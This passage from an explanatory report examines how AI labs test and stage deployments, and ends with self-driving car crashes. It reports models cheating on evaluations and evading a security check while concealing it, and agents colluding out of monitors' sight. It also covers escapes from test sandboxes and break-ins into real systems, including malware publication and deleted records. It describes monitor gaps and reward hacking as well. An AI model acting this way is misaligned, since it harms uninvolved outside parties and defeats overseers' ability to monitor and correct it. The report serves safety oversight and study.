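Longer tasks should make some feedback better but slower. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user, who can then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Cassano said Cursor was shortening its update cycle while it worked out the right settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer. A longer cycle keeps each faulty version in use longer. Even users who judge a finished program carefully cannot see failures that will only appear months later.

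### Later models and other systems

After Composer 2 launched, Cassano confirmed that live training was continuing but declined to discuss the reward signal. Cursor's later announcements emphasize other methods. Composer 2.5, from May 2026, was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. Cursor also addressed a limit of the earlier repair to tool calls, which was that one bad call among hundreds hardly changes the reward for a whole session. It added a hint at the point of the mistake and trained the model towards the answer it gave with the hint.

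In July the company released a larger model with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, including records of how developers work with agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a later model's reinforcement learning, which was weighted towards problems that take many hours. None of these three announcements mentions the live loop, so it is unclear from them whether Cursor still uses it.

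Outside benchmarks cannot show how much harm the training loop causes or prevents, because they measure a finished model on fixed tasks rather than the intermediate versions that people used during training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports tests of this kind by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Composer 2.5 took an average of 6.7 minutes per task.

Other developers are building similar systems. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents open-source software that updates a coding agent from users' decisions to accept or reject its work. In an account of a conference talk, AI Engineer (2026) describes a range from training once on stored records, through daily updates, to learning from each request before serving the next. Many businesses are still at the first stage. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, warns that long tasks with many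 tool calls can make this kind of training unstable.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that routinely updating a model's weights while it is in use is a problem of trust as well as engineering. One danger it lists is poisoning, in which people deliberately feed a system bad data, as many believe happened to Tay. Large batches give some protection, because a thousand hostile accounts would be only 0.1% of a million users. But those accounts could have more influence over a rare type of request. Another danger is that a rollback may not last. Restoring an old checkpoint removes what the model has learned, but the next few updates can teach it the same fault again if the company leaves the reward unchanged.

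## Replaying past conversations to predict harm before release

Cursor has to release each new version of Composer to find out how people react to it. OpenAI has a method that gives some of the same information without showing anyone the new model's replies. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply is harmful or dishonest. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

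### The five steps

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each one, and count. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast of its rate after release.
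5. If the company releases the model, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI released the reasoning models GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 faults for each of the last three models. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The researchers used GPT-5 to grade the responses for these faults.

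Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set before the model's release in March 2026, then replaced it about six weeks later, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual pre-release test for forbidden content uses difficult prompts, which are real messages that earlier models answered badly. When the real rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying past conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

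Those percentages stand for 12 of 13 cases for replay and 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which no model had produced in that test, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. In its one miss, replay forecast that sexual content would fall by a third between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose by two thirds.

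Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a log scale, where predicting half the true rate is an equally large error for common and rare faults. But some faults are always much more common than others, and a forecast that got little more than their ranking right would also have a high correlation. For example, GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content.

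For GPT-5.4, replay's average error was no lower than that of assuming the new model would have the same rates as the last one, though replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, and the company doesn't know in advance whether it will.

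The table shows four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast was excellent, whereas assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. In the third, on emotional dependence, replay predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its previous level. That error is worrying because emotional dependence is one of the harms alleged in the GPT-4o lawsuits. None of the 20 categories covers flattery in general, so replay would have caught an update like HH only if the search for new faults had found it or someone had added a category for it.

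### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The answer may be correct, but the user may think the model looked something up. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, after a training bug rewarded superficial browser use.

It was the only significant new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in these four releases. Their automated search would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out, using only conversations people had had with GPT-5. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about the fault and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search would find a rarer one.

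Calculator hacking became three times as common with GPT-5.4, although the forecast was that it would almost disappear. The forecast rate was 21 times too low.

A small canary release would quickly have shown that the forecast was too low. At the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the rule of three implies a 95% chance of at least one case within about 8,500 replies. A canary handling 10,000 conversations a day, counting one reply from each, would reach that number in about 20 hours and produce three cases on average. At the forecast rate, the same 95% chance would have required about 176,000 conversations.

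The figure of 8,500 holds only if someone recognizes every case. Few users would, because the reply looks like the result of an ordinary search and they can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader could read. A single case also doesn't show that the rate has gone up. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 11.0 to 35.2 takes about 62,000 replies from each version. The canary would need six days to collect that many and would cause about 15 extra cases, which is little harm because the fault is mild.

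### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the forecast errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the simulated rates were very different for the faults with the worst forecasts, probably because the simulation ran the model through different software from the live service. Without this problem, which OpenAI says it has since addressed, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

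The remaining error came from changes in what people ask. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Recent conversations are therefore better for replay than old ones. Such changes affect a canary less, because it compares two versions during the same week.

Shadow deployment would in principle avoid both kinds of error, because it uses current messages and the live service's own software. But a company can use replay before the candidate is ready for the live service, and can rerun the same conversations after each repair.

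Replay could also make a staged rollout safer. Li and colleagues' algorithm needs an initial belief about how harmful the candidate is. A replay forecast could supply one, with a margin based on past errors. For calculator hacking, a 20-fold margin would have meant planning for 34 cases per 100,000, close to the real rate.

### What neither method can show

Like shadow deployment, replay cannot show how people would react to the candidate's replies. For example, a count of dangerous answers doesn't measure how many users would have followed the advice.

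Replay also tests only one reply from the candidate model, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But many of the mental health crises linked to ChatGPT developed over hours of conversation, with each user message depending on what the chatbot had said before. If a candidate agrees with a delusion slightly more at every turn, replay measures only the first increase.

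According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method also cannot be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service with a million conversations a day, a fault at that rate would occur at least five times a day. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for such rare events.

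### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are much harder to test by replay, because an agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Running those commands on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to avoid, as it could in a shadow deployment.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and gave the imitator four aids:

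- the record of the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about as often as it would have by guessing.

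OpenAI has since used simulated tools before major releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than its predecessor. Monitoring of real use by OpenAI staff found increases of similar size. This is good evidence that the method can work for agents. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that such actions were still rare.

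OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks. Astra seriously misbehaved in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it read Slack messages using a secret token it had taken from a running service. The simulation revealed this tendency without giving Astra unrestricted access to live systems.

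However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. It still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Ordinary chat seems less affected, since GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

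Simulated tools show what an agent tries to do, but not what would have happened as a result. They cannot show whether a deleted file had a backup or whether an outside server would have blocked an attack. Some failures have been discovered only in real use, and OpenAI paused the internal deployment of one long-running model because of such failures.

### Are the forecasts still being checked?

The fifth step matters most for outsiders because it shows whether they should believe the next forecast. OpenAI has not always managed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) published forecasts from a version of the method that it called experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, the company had changed the method so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritize these comparisons for future models.

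OpenAI also reported no calculator hacking in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had improved the simulation by then, so this is better evidence than the GPT-5.4 forecast. But the GPT-5.4 forecast was also close to zero, and only the check after release revealed the error.

### Replay by outsiders

Independent researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymized chats. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these, their forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would have the lower rate of a fault, where guessing would give 50%.

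A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for faults connected with agents as for other faults, probably because few people used chatbots as agents when the data were collected. Outsiders also usually lack access to a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 and made concealed uncertainty especially hard to measure.

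Outsiders can therefore use public data to make a rough independent check on ordinary chat, but to do so before release, they would need the company to give them access to the candidate model.

### The privacy of the people whose conversations are replayed

Replay avoids exposing users to the candidate model's mistakes, but it reuses their past conversations. OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it to use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only totals. It excluded business accounts and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history.

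Even with these precautions, people who let a company use their data to improve its models may not expect a new model to answer their old messages about an illness or a divorce. Someone who knows them may also recognize the story after names and account details are removed.

Privacy protection can also make the forecasts less accurate. People who refuse to share their data may discuss more sensitive subjects than those who agree, and in that case replay would miss faults that mainly affect them. Removing personal details can distort the grading as well. OpenAI suspected that this had made GPT-5.5 appear to fabricate facts more often than it did.

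## Laboratory tests in 2026 that reached outside systems

A company can limit the harm from a new model by letting only its own staff use it. OpenAI did this with a model built to work alone for very long periods, which also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, then let a limited number of staff use the model again.

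### A submission that others had already copied

In one internal evaluation, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when the test environment's restrictions blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions and then submitted its code publicly.

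OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive world records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite the method. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest.

Outsiders probably gained from this mistake, since they got a useful method for free. But closing the submission could not remove the method from other people's code. If the submission had leaked a password, closing it would not have undone the leak either.

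In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the servers that ran an evaluation. When a security check stopped it, the model disguised its actions and told the user it was avoiding the check. Each step could look acceptable alone, so a safeguard that approves one action at a time could miss the plan. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.

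To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures. The model also doesn't misbehave every time in a recreated situation, so when it behaves well, the safeguards may not be the reason. OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be low severity. In one of these cases, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command failed only because it timed out.

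OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It did not say how many sessions this covered. If there were 1,000, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

### Four break-ins during evaluations of Claude

On 21 July 2026, a day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a different evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

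All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, because the exercises were meant to measure what the models could do.

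| Model | Effect on outsiders | How the model behaved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took one company's credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Concluded that its surroundings were simulated and continued |
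| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 4 per 100,000, is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. Anthropic searched every run that might have had internet access, and many of those may have had none. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among them would be 600 per 100,000. Four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they are not independent evidence.

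After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have missed another serious break-in, although the search relied on one version of Claude to recognize misconduct by other versions.

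### Months before anyone noticed

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic identified it on 24 July, at least 85 days later. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for at least six months, until August. By comparison, the slowest of the Claude Code repairs took 34 days.

The organisations Claude broke into did not shorten the delay. Anthropic sent notices to the first three on 27 July, and neither of the two it had reached by the end of the month had detected the break-in. A chatbot's users can complain about a bad answer, but these companies did not know they were part of a test.

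Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so all of them had ended by the time Anthropic looked. The delay still mattered because the companies could not replace the stolen credentials or check what else had changed until they knew, and Irregular's exercises continued in the meantime. If someone had read the January transcript within a week and checked the partner's other exercises, the later incidents might not have happened.

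Claude uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later.

No customers were using these models, so no users were exposed. For an agent with internet access, exposure depends instead on how many systems it can reach.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the researchers are from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

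They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this cheating, and about 700 agents joined it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI had limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July.

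Anthropic's models had found an open connection, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Checking the configuration would therefore not have been enough to prevent the attack by OpenAI's agents.

The message board also undermines the usual statistics, because the rule of three assumes that each trial is independent. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. When agents share what they learn, one agent's discovery can change the behaviour of hundreds of others, so a thousand harmless runs may reveal little about later runs.

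### Real websites

The summer's incidents all involved cybersecurity tests, in which the models had instructions to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder misconduct on real websites. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, accessed data that required payment or a token, and got around limits on its web tool.

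Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the names of the organisations and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. There is good reason for this secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's claim that the impact was minimal.

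*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. This restriction does not cover internal use, where some of the misconduct had occurred.

### A faulty setup or a misaligned model?

In July Anthropic said the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Claude had been told to attack and falsely told that everything it could reach was simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures, because all four incidents came from one partner's evaluations.

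The exercises had other flaws. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In two of the incidents, Claude could not reach its intended target, which gave it a reason to look elsewhere. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

Anthropic changed its view in September. It now thinks the models showed two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and a bias towards reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also conceded that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

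The best evidence for the new view comes from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through an incident and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the model was on the real internet, it more often acknowledged possible harm but continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual results from the incident without the rest of the session, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it had no attack to complete.

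Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated the attack as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often. A clear prompt might have prevented this incident, though a careful agent would have checked before deleting someone else's records.

The experiments also weakened the case for the "cautious optimism" Anthropic had expressed in July, which was based on the decision to stop by its internal research model, the newest of the three. When researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack. Because the decision to stop came from a single run, it may have been luck.

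Training may explain part of the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's public models did. Earlier in the year, the company had found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents but found no single cause.

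In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the incident is hard to blame on a mistaken connection.

Anthropic's later view is better supported, but it doesn't make the setup less important, because the break-ins required both failures:

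**chance that a run harms outsiders = chance that isolation fails × chance that the model then attacks**

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If these rates held in real tests and isolation failed in one run per thousand, Mythos 5 would attack about 80 times in 100,000 runs, and the newer models about 30 times each. If better checks reduced isolation failures to one in 10,000 runs, Mythos 5 would attack about 8 times.

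Better isolation may therefore prevent more harm in the short term. But it gives no protection when a test needs internet access, or when customers connect the model to their own systems after release. The 80% and 30% figures are also uncertain as forecasts, because the models' output always described the replica as simulated before they did harm, which was correct in this case.

### Did limited use work as intended?

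OpenAI presents its paused internal deployment as a success. Supervised use by a small number of staff revealed faults that the evaluations had missed, and OpenAI repaired them before expanding access. The company argues, as it did after the GPT-4o update, that evaluations cannot catch everything, so they must be followed by limited use that it can pause.

The record supports much of this. The people most exposed worked for OpenAI, and the known effects on outsiders were minor. If the company had released the same model to the public first, many more people could have connected it to their own files and accounts.

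California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

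Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's account partly supports this claim. Several weeks before 20 July, the company had already paused the long-running model, rebuilt its safeguards and restored access. It therefore appears to have known before the attack on Hugging Face that a model could get around the limits of a test environment.

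OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring at the time focused on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In OpenAI's defence, nobody had known about the flaw that its agents exploited. But similar incidents at other laboratories do not make the attack less foreseeable. A court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable in early July.

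Limiting a model's use to a few employees seems to have worked well as a way for laboratories to find faults. It protects outsiders much less, because it does not restrict what the model can reach. Hugging Face and the companies that Claude attacked had not agreed to take part in these tests, and they had to secure their systems again afterwards.

### Pauses and faster alarms

Both laboratories responded by stopping some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and later paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for more secure environments.

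Anthropic now asks outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. Partners should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents tend to look elsewhere when they cannot complete a task. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. That instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open, while a model that wrongly believes it is offline may treat real systems as simulated.

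Anthropic's new live monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. The two steps can take an hour in total, which is how long Claude's malicious software was online. An alarm followed by a pause could therefore have come too late for the 15 systems that ran the software, whereas blocking the upload would have protected all of them.

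OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is a large amount, and a company under pressure to release models has a reason to reduce it.

The laboratories have published some results for the new safeguards and models:

| Safeguard or model | Result |
|---|---|
| Newer Claude models in the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident | Harmful action about 30% of the time, down from about 80% |
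| Anthropic's live blocking | Reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents |
| Safeguards on the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Safeguards in Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |
| OpenAI's monitor for long sessions | Caught "considerably more" misbehaviour, with no figure |

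Almost all of these results come from incidents the laboratories already knew about, so they may overstate how well the safeguards would catch something new. The most worrying failure is in the fifth row, where the monitor accepted Mythos 5's written claim that its surroundings were simulated. Bonta also notes OpenAI's own statement in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

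The other measures are rules or targets. OpenAI did not say in its August announcement how often staff receive an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic did not say in its own how many partners follow its practices. Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of its isolated environment to reach something it should not have. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes similar to those at one partner, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

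Suspending live web access for an evaluation should prevent nearly all the harm it could do to outside websites, but it makes the evaluation less realistic. Simulated tools can restore some of that realism, as in OpenAI's tests of coding agents, but a model may suspect that the tools are simulated.

### Restricted and withheld models

The laboratories have also limited who can use their most capable models. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, only to selected partners. This reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but unauthorized users have already gained access to Mythos at least once, according to The Next Web.

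Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach this level under the company's rules. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

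OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to block launches over a model's behaviour, and it visibly did so here.

Withholding a model protects customers from its faults, but testing it can still harm other people. Three of the four models in Anthropic's incidents were being evaluated before release or were never meant for the public in that form.

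### Independent checks

Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview staff, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so Anthropic's account of why its models attacked real systems still rests mainly on its own analysis.

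In October, METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

METR had greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on evidence readers could not see.

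## Self-driving cars tested on public roads

METR could investigate Anthropic's incidents only because Anthropic agreed. When a self-driving car kills or injures someone, public agencies can reconstruct what its software detected in each fraction of a second and take away the car company's permits. Two well-documented crashes, in 2018 and 2023, involved pedestrians who had no part in the tests.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

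On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took this timeline from the car's records for its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

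| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognized an emergency and began a one-second delay before any braking |
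| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver began to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though Uber's safety drivers told investigators that this happened routinely, and Uber used motorized dummies to train them for it.

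Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It would not brake hard just to soften the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and said that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its drivers.

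Uber had removed or neglected several protections:

- It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered and the brakes could not choose between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, this braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.
- It had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, which let it run more test cars.
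- It rarely checked the video of its drivers, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in the previous year.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo so that both braking systems could run together. It resumed testing nine months later on a one-mile loop, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph.

Uber's cars had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that many miles without a death shows only that the death rate is probably below one per 187,000 miles. That limit is more than 500 times the national rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles.

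### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running a paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The car had tracked the woman and the Nissan before they collided but did not predict the collision. It could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent its braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

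The software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as programmed. It started moving about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote operator had connected. The woman's legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout. The car stopped early only because it detected a wheel slipping. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found, in a report released by Cruise (2024), that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff did not mention the dragging in the first meetings with state and federal regulators. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) said the video it was shown ended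 when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

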